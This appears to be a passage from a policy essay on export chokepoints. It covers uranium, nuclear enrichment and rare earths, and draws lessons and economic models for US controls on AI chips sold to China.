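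The Trust's main target was the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, to which Belgium granted exclusive rights. According to the US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, the Trust hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years. It also sought complete control of Portugal's uranium, and Britain obtained control over exports of thorium-bearing sand from Travancore, in southern India. The committee, which directed the Trust, approved a policy of seeking exclusive control over all deposits worldwide.

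Groves was frank about the limits of this policy. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), a secret letter to the secretary of war, he estimated who controlled each class of uranium deposit:

| Deposits | Trust countries | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Lower grade, ready for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
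| Low grade, usable in ten years or more if cost is no object | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

The 97 percent figure covered only countries that already produced uranium. Groves wrote that the Trust had no chance of controlling all the world's uranium and thorium. He discounted the Soviet deposits because developing them would make sense only if Moscow ignored the cost. He told the committee that developing them would take a revolution in extraction methods.

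### Why 97 percent was not enough

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, in the autumn of 1945 Groves gave Congress estimates of 5 to 20 years for a Soviet bomb, then told the Senate that 20 was more likely than 15 if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy.

Most people thought uranium was rare because hardly anyone had looked for it. Before the war its main use was as a yellow pigment. Once governments wanted uranium, prospectors found a good deal of it, and the Trust helped by offering several countries incentives to explore. The Soviet Union took most of its first ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia while it built mines in Central Asia. By 1948, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the country had enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment.

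A bomb program also needs a fixed amount of ore, however large the world market is. Groves assumed in his letter that 100 tons of uranium and thorium was the smallest practical working stock. East Germany alone produced 230,400 tonnes of uranium between 1947 and 1990, an average of more than 5,000 tonnes a year. A monopolist with 97 percent of a market can therefore fail if the remaining 3 percent meets a rival's needs.

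The purchases did delay the Soviet Union. Gordin counts the uranium shortage among the things that slowed the Soviet project most. Soviet participants said that uranium they seized in Germany at the end of the war saved them at least a year, which suggests that ore was the limiting factor at that stage. Groves's larger mistake was to judge Soviet behavior by normal costs. Stalin could impose the expense on an impoverished population, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send geologists across the country.

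*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, published in 1946, based an American plan for international control of atomic energy on the need for uranium in any large-scale program. It argued that preventing misuse would be vastly harder if bombs could be made from clay or iron. Uranium later turned out to be common, so no government could corner the supply any longer, but large-scale programs still needed it and inspectors could still keep account of it.

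### Fuel with conditions

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 2 to 3 percent, and weapons need more than 90. Enrichment, the process that raises the percentage, took enormous plants. According to a 1975 GAO report, the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale in the early 1970s, from three plants it had built for weapons.

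American law required a government to sign an Agreement for Cooperation before any of its power companies could buy enriched uranium from the United States. The agreements required safeguards, meaning records and inspections to show that no material went into weapons. Customers also had to keep buying, because a typical reactor replaces a third of its fuel about every 18 months (*Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986)).

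The US State Department's 1974 *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* noted that a country's dependence on American refuelling helped enforce its promises. The United States could also impose safeguards on foreign-built reactors that ran on American fuel. The foreign direct product rule gives Washington a similar hold over foreign-made chips today.

### How a shortage helped the competitors

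A shortage of enrichment helped to end the American monopoly, although the monopoly had not depended on one. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery. Its plants could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of about 290,000 megawatts. By 30 June 1974 it had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000.

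The commission could stretch this capacity by using more natural uranium. The amount needed for each kilogram of fuel is

Natural uranium (kilograms) = (P − W) ÷ (N − W)

Making a kilogram of fuel that is 3 percent uranium-235 takes 5.5 kilograms of natural uranium if the waste is 0.2 percent uranium-235. Leaving 0.3 percent in the waste raises that to 6.6 kilograms but cuts the enrichment work by about a fifth. The commission thought this and other changes would let it serve 320,000 megawatts, which still left it 44,000 short.

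The United States therefore had to ration, and on 9 June 1974 it stopped signing long-term contracts, except for those that President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran. If it had then served the remaining customers in order of application, Western Europe would have received one of the 33 firm contracts it wanted and Japan 25 of 27. Officials instead gave some of Japan's 25 to France, West Germany and Spain. Another 45 foreign requests got contracts that would take effect only if American regulators approved the recycling of plutonium as reactor fuel. The shortage had thus led the United States to make promises that depended on the use of plutonium, which made proliferation easier because plutonium can also be used in bombs.

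The commission then stopped taking new orders and waited for private companies to build the next plant, which would cost about $3 billion. None had committed to doing so by early 1975. The interagency group warned that this "contracting gap" was pushing customers to look for other suppliers or build their own plants, and GAO added that the United States could lose its influence over nuclear policy abroad.

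The competitors predated the gap. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed in 1970 to found the enrichment company Urenco. France was leading a second group, Eurodif. In the spring of 1974, before the order book closed, European utilities were avoiding long American contracts so they could buy from these suppliers later. But Urenco and Eurodif had yet to build most of their capacity, and the Soviet Union could deliver immediately. It had been offering enrichment to Western countries since 1973 (*The Soviet uranium industry and exports of nuclear materials and services*), at slightly lower prices and on more flexible terms.

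American dominance of Europe's enriched uranium supply ended quickly. In 1977 Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told a Senate subcommittee that two-thirds of the uranium then fueling Western Europe's nuclear plants had been enriched in Soviet plants (NZPA's *Soviets’ $200M nuclear business*). By 1990 most of the world's utilities could buy from any of the four main producers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia now has about 40 percent of the world market, and the United States came to rely on Russian fuel after its own enrichment company failed (Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)*).

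Congress nevertheless tightened the conditions on American nuclear exports in 1978. Neff and Jacoby (1979), in *Nonproliferation Strategy in a Changing Nuclear Fuel Market*, seriously doubted that the United States could still change the world's rules through its own sales. Customers who disliked the American conditions could now buy from other sellers.

This history is relevant to today's chip shortage. Exclusive supply gives a government leverage only while customers expect to get the product on acceptable terms. A long waiting list gives them a reason to finance a competitor, and chip designers are now considering Intel because TSMC's packaging lines are full.

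### Inspections and common rules

The system that replaced the American monopoly began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material. India had not joined, so the treaty did not bind it. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

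Soon afterwards West Germany agreed to sell fuel facilities to Brazil, and France agreed to sell one to Pakistan. Such plants enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so a buyer could use them to make its own bomb material. In *A Market-Sharing Approach to the World Nuclear Sales Problem*, Senator Abraham Ribicoff called these sales the first sharp break by major industrial countries with American nonproliferation policy. He feared that competition for reactor orders would lead exporters to offer dangerous technology as a bonus.

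Nuclear exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The first seven included the Soviet Union and France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their guidelines, published in 1978, listed nuclear goods that members would export only under IAEA safeguards and only if the buyer promised not to use them for nuclear explosives. Members also agreed to restrain sales of enrichment and plutonium separation plants.

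The United States adopted this approach only after trying to act alone. Resources' *Limiting Nuclear Proliferation* describes the unilateral US strategy of early 1977 as counterproductive and reports that a more cooperative one had replaced it by April.

Each new enrichment company weakened the American monopoly, but a new supplier that joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group and follows its rules does not give buyers easier terms. The group's controls can therefore last even as supply grows and new firms enter, as long as those firms' governments join, as China did in 2004. However, one large supplier outside the group, or a member that makes exceptions, can undo much of the controls' effect.

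### How well the rules held

France withdrew from the Pakistani deal in 1978. Pakistan still built a bomb, because A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked on Urenco's centrifuges for a Dutch subcontractor, took the designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought many of the parts separately from European companies, and export lists did not cover all of them. Urenco had ended the American monopoly and unintentionally given Pakistan a way to enrich uranium. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

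IAEA inspections missed a large secret enrichment program in Iraq. The agency had regularly inspected the sites that Iraq declared, but inspectors discovered the program elsewhere after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the suppliers added goods with both civilian and nuclear uses to their lists in 1992 and began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, though countries can decline to sign it. Even so, an Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 before inspectors had found it.

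Inspections can detect a weapons program without stopping it, as happened in North Korea. In 1992 inspectors found that the country's declarations about plutonium did not match their samples. Other governments failed to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The suppliers have also made exceptions for political reasons, as CoCom's members did. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from the requirement to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. China has cited an older agreement to justify supplying more reactors to Pakistan.

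By contrast, South Africa dismantled its bombs, joined the treaty in 1991 and let the IAEA check its nuclear material accounts. Argentina and Brazil gave up secret enrichment programs and opened their facilities to each other and to the IAEA. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances, the cost of a bomb and American pressure explain part of the difference, so inspections and supplier rules cannot explain all of it. Still, they have worked for half a century despite competition among several sellers, which neither American monopoly could have survived. Proposals to inspect AI chips draw on this precedent.

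### China's export cuts of 2010

By 2010 China mined about 97 percent of the world's rare earths. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, attribute this to cheap labor, lax environmental rules and the luck that China's largest rare-earth mine also produced iron, which helped pay its fixed costs.

In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the year by about 40 percent, to about 30,000 tonnes. In September Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and rare-earth shipments to Japan faltered. Beijing denied that it had ordered an embargo. The political scientist Iain Johnston found no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data and questioned whether there had been an embargo.

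Gholz and Hughes think there was an embargo. They argue the trade was so small that one modest ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met a large part of Japan's normal demand, so the customs data would not necessarily show an embargo. That argument makes the embargo hard to disprove, but Japanese officials also told them that local Chinese customs offices had applied a central order unevenly. For their purposes, it was enough that Japanese companies believed in the embargo and acted accordingly.

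Rare earth prices rose sharply, then fell. The price of neodymium oxide, used for magnets, went from about $20 a kilogram in 2009 to well over $200 in 2011, but had fallen by more than half by the end of 2012.

### How the buyers adjusted

Some buyers and sellers evaded the quota. Chinese exporters shipped rare earths as lightly processed alloys, which the quota did not cover, and smugglers took out more. Other buyers hoarded, and Gholz and Hughes cite the example of Santoku, a Japanese company that held a year's supply of magnet grinding waste it could recycle. Its customers asked it to build the stock up to two years' supply instead of using it. Such hoarding protects a buyer against a longer cut-off but pushes prices up in the short run.

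Manufacturers also found that they needed less of these metals. Hitachi Metals developed magnets with less dysprosium, the rare earth that keeps them working at high temperatures. Research on recycling and substitutes was successful enough that Japanese demand for some of the metals did not recover after supplies returned. Some of the decline was not a response to China, since LED lamps were already replacing fluorescent lamps that used yttrium. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, a later economic study, found that the restrictions led to so much innovation abroad that the foreign industries they hurt may also have benefited from them.

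New mining came last, when the Australian company Lynas expanded production and an American company, Molycorp, reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. By then China's export quotas hardly mattered. Foreign customers were buying so little in 2011 and 2012 that Chinese exporters did not use their full quotas. China abolished the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

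Gholz and Hughes conclude that Japan escaped most of the harm, even though China's dominance made this nearly a best case for economic sanctions. That conclusion is stronger for the long run than for the first weeks. Japan released the captain in late September, and by their account China then ended the embargo. China won no change in the status of the islands, but if the embargo contributed to the release, it achieved its immediate aim before new mines or magnets could have helped Japan.

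### From quotas to licences

China did not restrict rare earths during the trade war of 2019 and 2020, although it threatened to, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold*. Gholz argued at the time, in an article for CNN, that the industry could weather any Chinese trade battle. From 2023, as American chip controls tightened, China began to use its position much more often:

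| Start | Chinese control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths and for processing technology; claim over some goods made abroad | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

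The December 2024 ban came a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory. Traders soon found ways around the ban, and American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico jumped.

The April 2025 licences had a much quicker effect. Within weeks, manufacturers abroad ran short of magnets, and in May Ford stopped work at a plant in Chicago for about a week. European prices for dysprosium roughly tripled. Gholz underestimated how much harm China could do in the first weeks, though his account of the longer run may still prove right.

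In September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on listed companies to their majority-owned subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced its broadest controls. A company in any country would need Chinese permission to export a product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1 percent of it. This requirement closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports of materials for chips made with 14-nanometre or more advanced processes, and for AI research with possible military uses.

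ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod Rare Earth Export Controls* concluded that the rule could affect almost the whole technology supply chain but expressed doubt that China could enforce it, especially in the chip industry, which uses small quantities. Three weeks later, before enforcement had been tested, the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, and both sides suspended their latest measures for a year.

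The truce has survived through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China prolonged it by two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the suspension never covered the April 2025 licences. After another meeting between Trump and Xi, China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). Two-month extensions let China maintain the threat of controls, since it can restore them by letting the suspension expire.

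### Why the leverage returned

The new mines of the 2010s relieved only part of the chokepoint. Separating the metals in the ore takes many chemical steps because they behave almost alike, and most of that work stayed in China. For years the Mountain Pass mine shipped its concentrate there for processing. Camba (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, puts China's share at about 90 percent of refining and nearly all magnet manufacturing. Akimitsu found that for every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves were the least geographically concentrated stage of supply and refining was the most. A government that counts new mines can therefore overestimate its alternatives.

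China's state-owned producers then repeatedly raised output and drove prices down, which ruined or weakened the new suppliers and discouraged stockpiling and recycling. Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Gholz and Hughes record that Lynas survived because Japanese investors rescued it. Each year, it made sense for most buyers to choose the cheap Chinese metal, and dependence on China returned.

A hypothetical example shows roughly what it would cost to prevent this. If a refinery outside China makes 5,000 tonnes a year and needs $40 a kilogram more than the market price, it loses $200 million a year. That is little compared with the value of the cars and electronics that contain the magnets, but no single carmaker wants to pay it while its competitors buy from China. In July 2025 the US Defense Department took on part of this cost by guaranteeing the current owner of Mountain Pass $110 a kilogram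 for its main magnet metals for ten years, about twice the market price at the time.

Licensing also suits China better than quotas did. A quota raises prices for every foreign buyer, which helps finance new mines. With licences, officials can supply most civilian customers while refusing an arms manufacturer, which leaves competitors a smaller market. Camba describes this as regulation rather than embargo. In 2025, however, slow approvals raised prices for everyone.

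Beijing also gets information from licensing, because applicants have to name their customers and describe how the metals will be used. In 2025 foreign companies complained that officials wanted sensitive details about production. StrategyPage's *China's .1% Rare Earth Chokehold* quotes a London School of Economics blog that called the 0.1 percent rule "a powerful tracing tool". Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect therefore applies to minerals too. Officials who know which factory has no other supplier can apply the next restriction where it will do the most damage.

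It is uncertain how long China's leverage over rare earths will last. An essay published by both ChinaTalk and the Foundation for American Innovation predicts that it will decline in the medium term as other countries build refineries and reduce their needs, and argues that this gives Beijing a reason to extract concessions soon. War on the Rocks judged that the American hold on semiconductors would outlast the Chinese hold on rare earths. On technical difficulty alone that is plausible, because refining is an old industry and nobody outside ASML has built a commercial EUV machine. But rare earths were already the easier chokepoint to relieve in 2010. Foreign governments could have paid for refineries over the next fifteen years but mostly didn't, and in 2025 China could still stop a car factory in Chicago.

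### Japan and South Korea in 2019

In July 2019, Japan began requiring individual licences for three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and screens. Japan cited security concerns, but the move followed South Korean court rulings against Japanese companies over wartime forced labor. Chip production in South Korea never stopped, partly because Japan granted licences. The outcome differed among the three materials.

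South Korean companies largely replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers. Firms such as Soulbrain increased their output of very pure grades, and Japan's share of South Korean imports of the chemical fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2022. Japanese producers lost sales they had little hope of recovering.

Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used in lithography, was much harder to replace. Japan's share of imports fell only from about 93 to 77 percent. Some of the new supply came from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR had a joint venture, so buyers avoided Japan's export licences but still relied largely on Japanese technology. A South Korean firm, Dongjin Semichem, eventually developed a photoresist for EUV machines, but Japanese products kept most of the market.

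South Korean companies developed their own versions of fluorinated polyimide, a film for folding screens, and Samsung moved some of its phones to ultra-thin glass, but imports from Japan continued. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, when relations improved.

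## Do controls speed up the search for substitutes?

After Japan restricted hydrogen fluoride in 2019, South Korean firms learned to make most of what they needed, and Japanese producers probably lost those sales for good. Critics of American chip controls expect the same in China, on a much larger scale. Studies of Chinese companies partly support this prediction. Companies the United States restricted mostly shrank, but Chinese suppliers that could replace American goods became more inventive. China still makes far fewer AI chips than it needs, and nobody has shown how many it would make without the controls.

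### How denial could defeat itself

The argument for selling China some lithography machines is that its factories will not risk using a domestic machine while they can buy ASML's. The same reasoning applies to any restricted product. A ban sends customers to the domestic supplier and gives them a reason to help it improve, while the American firm loses revenue that paid for research. If the domestic product becomes good enough, the ban will have ended the dependence that made it effective. ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank, argues that the United States is "effectively accelerating China's progress in AI chips" in this way.

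Ansgar Baums makes the fullest case that controls speed up the search for substitutes in the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024). Chinese strategy papers were already discussing the risks of dependence on foreign chips in 2009. A 2014 government plan set up an investment fund that raised about $20 billion, and a second round in 2019 added $32 billion. The early results were poor. Foreign products were better and cheaper, and Chinese technology companies with ambitions abroad did not want to handicap themselves by buying local ones. Some of the money went to companies with no record in the industry. Baums argues that the American controls then created the willing customers that the funding had not.

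A separate Chinese supply chain would also make it harder for governments to monitor AI through its hardware. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying China chips could eventually lead to one, though they think building it would be incredibly hard. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports estimates that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chipmaking may not stay concentrated much longer than that.

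### A model of a target that prepares

The idea that dependence gives a trading partner power goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1945 studied countries whose trade was concentrated on a few large partners. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) extends this idea by modeling how the target responds. In its basic model, one dominant state sells a valuable input, and firms in many other countries can use that input, a domestic substitute, or both. Each input works better the more firms use it, but only the dominant state's version gains from users worldwide.

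The model runs in three steps:

1. Each government sets its policies in advance. It may subsidize the home substitute or restrict the foreign input.
2. The dominant state makes demands on foreign firms, such as payments or political concessions, and threatens to cut off any firm that refuses.
3. Each firm complies if that costs it less than losing the input would. Production then takes place.

The most that the dominant state can demand is therefore

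Power = value of the firm with the input − value without it

Suppose a firm is worth $100 million with the foreign input and $40 million without it. The dominant state can demand up to $60 million. If the firm's government spends $10 million on a home substitute that raises the firm's value without the input to $70 million, the largest possible demand falls to $30 million. If the dominant state demands the maximum, the country now keeps $60 million after paying the subsidy, up from $40 million. The two countries together are $10 million poorer, and the subsidy benefits the country only because its government expects pressure.

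In the basic model, every foreign government gives up the dominant state's input entirely. All of them would have been better off without coercion. The dominant state loses too, so it can gain by committing to demand less. The United States would struggle to make such a commitment credible for chips. Nvidia designed processors for China that stayed below the October 2022 limits, and a year later Washington changed the limits to cover those processors.

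Clayton and colleagues also find that a little diversification can remove a lot of power. In the standard version of the production function they use, losing a supplier multiplies the effective price of an input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1))

Here s is the supplier's share of what the buyer spends on the input, and ε, which must be above 1, measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. With ε at 3, losing a supplier with a 95 percent share multiplies the price by 4.5. At 85 percent the multiple is 2.6, and at 75 percent it is 2. The first ten points of diversification lower the multiple most, but a country may not be able to achieve them, as with China, which has no domestic EUV machine to expand from.

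The model was built around financial services, and its dominant state uses threats to win concessions. American chip controls mostly block sales outright. That gives the target even more reason to improve its own product, since no concession will get it the foreign one. Beijing's restrictions on the H200, which Washington does license, look much like the model's first step.

### What happened to Chinese companies

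The clearest evidence of induced substitution comes from an older rule. In June 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 of them after a review. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped products as a comparison:

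Effect = change at firms that had imported controlled goods − change at firms that had imported only dropped goods

Imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average. Imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not replace the lost imports. The affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents, and the effect grew over time. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the controlled goods, but not significantly more on other subjects.

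One limit of the study is that officials did not drop the 18 products at random. They considered military usefulness, the size of American exports and availability elsewhere, so importers of the dropped products may have differed from importers of the others in ways that earlier trends do not reveal. The jump in suppliers' patents also probably started from a small number, because the chance that a supplier filed any related patent rose by only 4.4 percentage points. And a patent doesn't show that anyone made a working substitute.

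Later studies, which cover the Entity List, agree less. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) compared the patents of companies on the list with those of unlisted companies in the same sectors with similar records. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) made a similar comparison of company finances. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* covers research spending at publicly traded manufacturers. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) traced the effects on suppliers and customers.

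| Study | Companies | Change compared with similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007 | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Their Chinese suppliers | Related patents up 361% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | On the Entity List | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
| Cao and colleagues | On the Entity List | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% adjusted for quality |
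| Cao and colleagues | In fields that supply sanctioned fields | Modest rise in patents |
| Albertson and colleagues | On the Entity List | Revenue down 58%, staff 33%, assets 36% |
| Han and colleagues | Suppliers of targeted companies | Higher productivity, more original inventions |

The rise in research intensity may not mean that companies did more research, because economists usually measure intensity as research spending divided by sales. If a company's sales fell by 58 percent and its research budget stayed the same, its intensity would more than double. Companies can also spend more on research and get fewer results. Cao and colleagues found that the entire decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without such partners filed more patents than before.

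Albertson and colleagues found no significant effect on solvency and concluded that listing makes companies smaller but does not generally put them out of business. However, they included only companies with at least three years of data after listing, which excluded any that collapsed within a year or two of being listed. Only 149 of 1,227 listed companies had enough data. The losses could also be smaller than they look, because a company can move business to a new, unlisted entity.

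The evidence is most consistent for suppliers. Three of these studies used different methods and found more invention among companies that make what the targets had been buying, or in the fields that supply them. This invention matters more to how long a chokepoint lasts than the target's own finances do. Huawei, for example, can lose sales while the toolmakers and chemical firms it depends on improve.

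South Korea's experience suggests that some substitution may not show up in research figures. In *Firm Responses to Export Controls*, Baek, Hayakawa and Park (2026) studied Korean companies able to make the materials Japan restricted. These companies did not increase their research spending but did add tangible assets, a category that includes plants and equipment. A firm that already knows how to make a product may need a factory and a guaranteed customer to replace an import, but little new research.

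### How much has China replaced?

Chinese suppliers met 13.6 percent of China's demand for chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, against a target of roughly 50 percent for 2025. The share varies widely by type of equipment, since Chinese toolmakers have come much further in etching than in lithography.

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market can rise even if their output doesn't. KIEP's *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China* reports a 32.5 percent drop in China's imports of chipmaking equipment after the October 2022 controls. Suppose a country buys 100 machines, of which 13.6 are domestic, and its imports then fall by 32.5 percent. The domestic share rises to 18.9 percent even if local toolmakers sell no more machines than before. Showing that controls have strengthened Chinese toolmakers therefore requires data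 on their sales as well as their share.

Chinese factories are still far from replacing the AI chips Nvidia could sell to China. IFP estimated that without chip exports to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted exports of the H200 could cut that lead to as little as 1.2 times.

Chinese firms have made more progress in designing AI chips than in producing them. Baums cites press reports from August 2023 that a new Huawei processor was comparable to Nvidia's A100, one of the chips covered by the October 2022 controls. Developers who switch to such a processor have to rewrite their software, which is one of the main difficulties of leaving Nvidia. Having done that, they would have less reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington lifted every control.

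### Would China have done it anyway?

Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* also describes China's drive for "indigenous innovation" as long-standing. This rebuts the claim that the controls created the program. Baums, however, argues that they made a failing program work, and the early failures he describes support his argument.

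Baums counts a crackdown on corruption in the chip industry among the benefits that China got from American controls, but the investigations he cites took place in the summer of 2022, before the broad controls of that October. Earlier American action against Huawei could have contributed to the crackdown, as could eight years of disappointing results from the state fund.

Beijing now also protects the Chinese market through its quota for domestic equipment and its restrictions on the H200. Ending American controls would therefore not automatically bring back American sellers' old customers. Beijing might have taken these steps without any controls, but Chinese companies would have had much more reason to resist if foreign suppliers had still been reliable.

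Engineers also learn from imported machines, by running them and taking them apart, and from foreign colleagues. Ma, Wang and Zhu, in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model in which trade carries knowledge between countries, and estimated it with data on trade and patent citations. In their simulations, American export controls slow technological progress in both China and the United States, because China receives much less knowledge from abroad and American firms do less research. So China can work harder on substitutes and still advance more slowly overall. The estimated size of that effect depends on how well patent citations capture what engineers learn, and they probably miss a lot of what engineers learn on the factory floor.

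Money is a poor replacement for this kind of experience, as SMEE's long struggle with lithography showed. The critics fairly respond that SMEE lacked customers as well as skill, and that the controls are now providing the customers. Customers can shorten the learning, but the machines still have to run for years before their makers find out what goes wrong.

### When would a control backfire?

A control that speeds up domestic suppliers can still work, because the target also loses its imports and domestic output has to grow enough to replace them. Suppose a country imports 1 million AI chips a year and makes 100,000, and that without a control its own output would grow by 40 percent a year. A ban ends the imports but makes domestic output grow faster. The table shows the first year in which the country would have more new chips under the ban than without it.

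| Growth of domestic output under the ban | If imports would have stayed level | If imports would have grown 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Year 8 | Year 35 |
| 60% | Year 7 | Year 18 |
| 80% | Year 5 | Year 10 |

If imports would have stayed level without the ban, the country makes up for the chips it missed in the early years in year 7 at the earliest. If imports would have kept growing, as China's demand for AI chips suggests, the ban would have to speed up the growth of domestic production very sharply to backfire within a decade. These estimates count chips without adjusting for quality, so better foreign chips would make the dates later. Smuggling and stockpiles would reduce the early losses.

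The International Center for Law & Economics argues that how the controls should be judged depends on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more. In the slower case, it warns, the controls could be counterproductive because China might become self-sufficient in the meantime. The controls don't backfire within three years in any of the table's cases. Over ten years, whether they backfire depends almost entirely on how much the ban speeds up domestic growth, which nobody has measured.

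### The missing comparison

To measure whether controls speed up the search for substitutes, researchers would need to know how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. Comparing listed and unlisted companies does not show this, because it misses anything that affects both groups, such as a national subsidy program adopted in response to the controls. Cao and colleagues found that unlisted companies working in a sanctioned field also filed somewhat fewer patents, so the comparison probably understates the harm to listed firms.

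It is also getting harder to compare listed companies with similar unlisted ones, because fewer remain unlisted as the Entity List grows. According to CSIS, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the list from 2014 to 2018, and 264 in 2024. Stockpiling distorts the trade figures, because purchases rise before a control and fall afterwards even if the buyer's needs have not changed. Baums cites a 64.8 percent yearly increase in ASML's sales to China around the time of the first controls.

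Better data on equipment could bring researchers much closer to an answer. The United States restricted many tools in October 2022 and more in December 2024, but had not restricted hybrid bonding tools as of February 2026. With yearly Chinese sales for each type of tool, researchers could see whether domestic suppliers gained market share faster once a tool was restricted than in tools that were still unrestricted. Data on repeat orders would be especially useful, because a factory may buy one domestic machine to please officials but is more likely to buy ten more if the first one worked. Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers hold most of these records and have little reason to share them.

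### Which chokepoints last?

Baums argues that chokepoints rarely last, whatever the product. He says managers in the chip industry see their field as mostly applied science, with more than one way to reach a goal and no secret recipe that protects anyone for long. His main example is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, in which Huawei replaced Qualcomm's processor with its own. Qualcomm was expected to lose 60 million sales in 2024 as a result.

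The phone shows that Huawei could replace a chip, but it could do so because SMIC already had ASML's machines to make the new one. China had moved its dependence one step up the supply chain, to a product that is much harder to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) offers a more useful test than market share. It looks at how much switching costs, how long a substitute takes to qualify, how large inventories are and how long new capacity takes to build. The record so far differs a great deal from product to product:

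| Product | Replacement so far | Does Baums's claim hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processors | Huawei replaced Qualcomm's in 2023 | Yes, while older foreign machines keep running |
| Hydrogen fluoride | South Korea cut Japan's import share from 42% to 8% in four years | Yes |
| AI processors | Huawei designs its own, but supply is small | Partly |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT has low yields and little output | Not yet, perhaps by 2028 |
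| Photoresist | Japan kept 77% of South Korea's imports | Mostly not |
| EUV lithography | China's prototype had exposed no wafer by August 2026 | No, probably not before the late 2030s |

Baums is right about products that the target's companies nearly know how to make, where a ban mainly gives those companies the buyers they lacked. He is much less convincing about products that a network of suppliers took decades to learn to make. He counts ASML's machines among the technologies whose lead is more fragile than policymakers think, and says ASML's executives agree. That may be true, but a lead that could disappear in fifteen years is still long enough for a government that wants to delay a rival by five.

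Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further than Baums and predicts that any single point of control will be circumvented. It points to better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. These weaken chip controls without replacing the supplier. A Chinese company that smuggles in Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia and buys fewer chips from Huawei.

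AI chips are the hardest case to judge because they combine both kinds of product. Chinese firms can design capable processors, and the controls have very likely sped up that work. But they still need good memory and lithography machines to make the processors in large numbers. Until they have those, denying China finished AI chips will continue to limit its computing power, however good Huawei's designs become.

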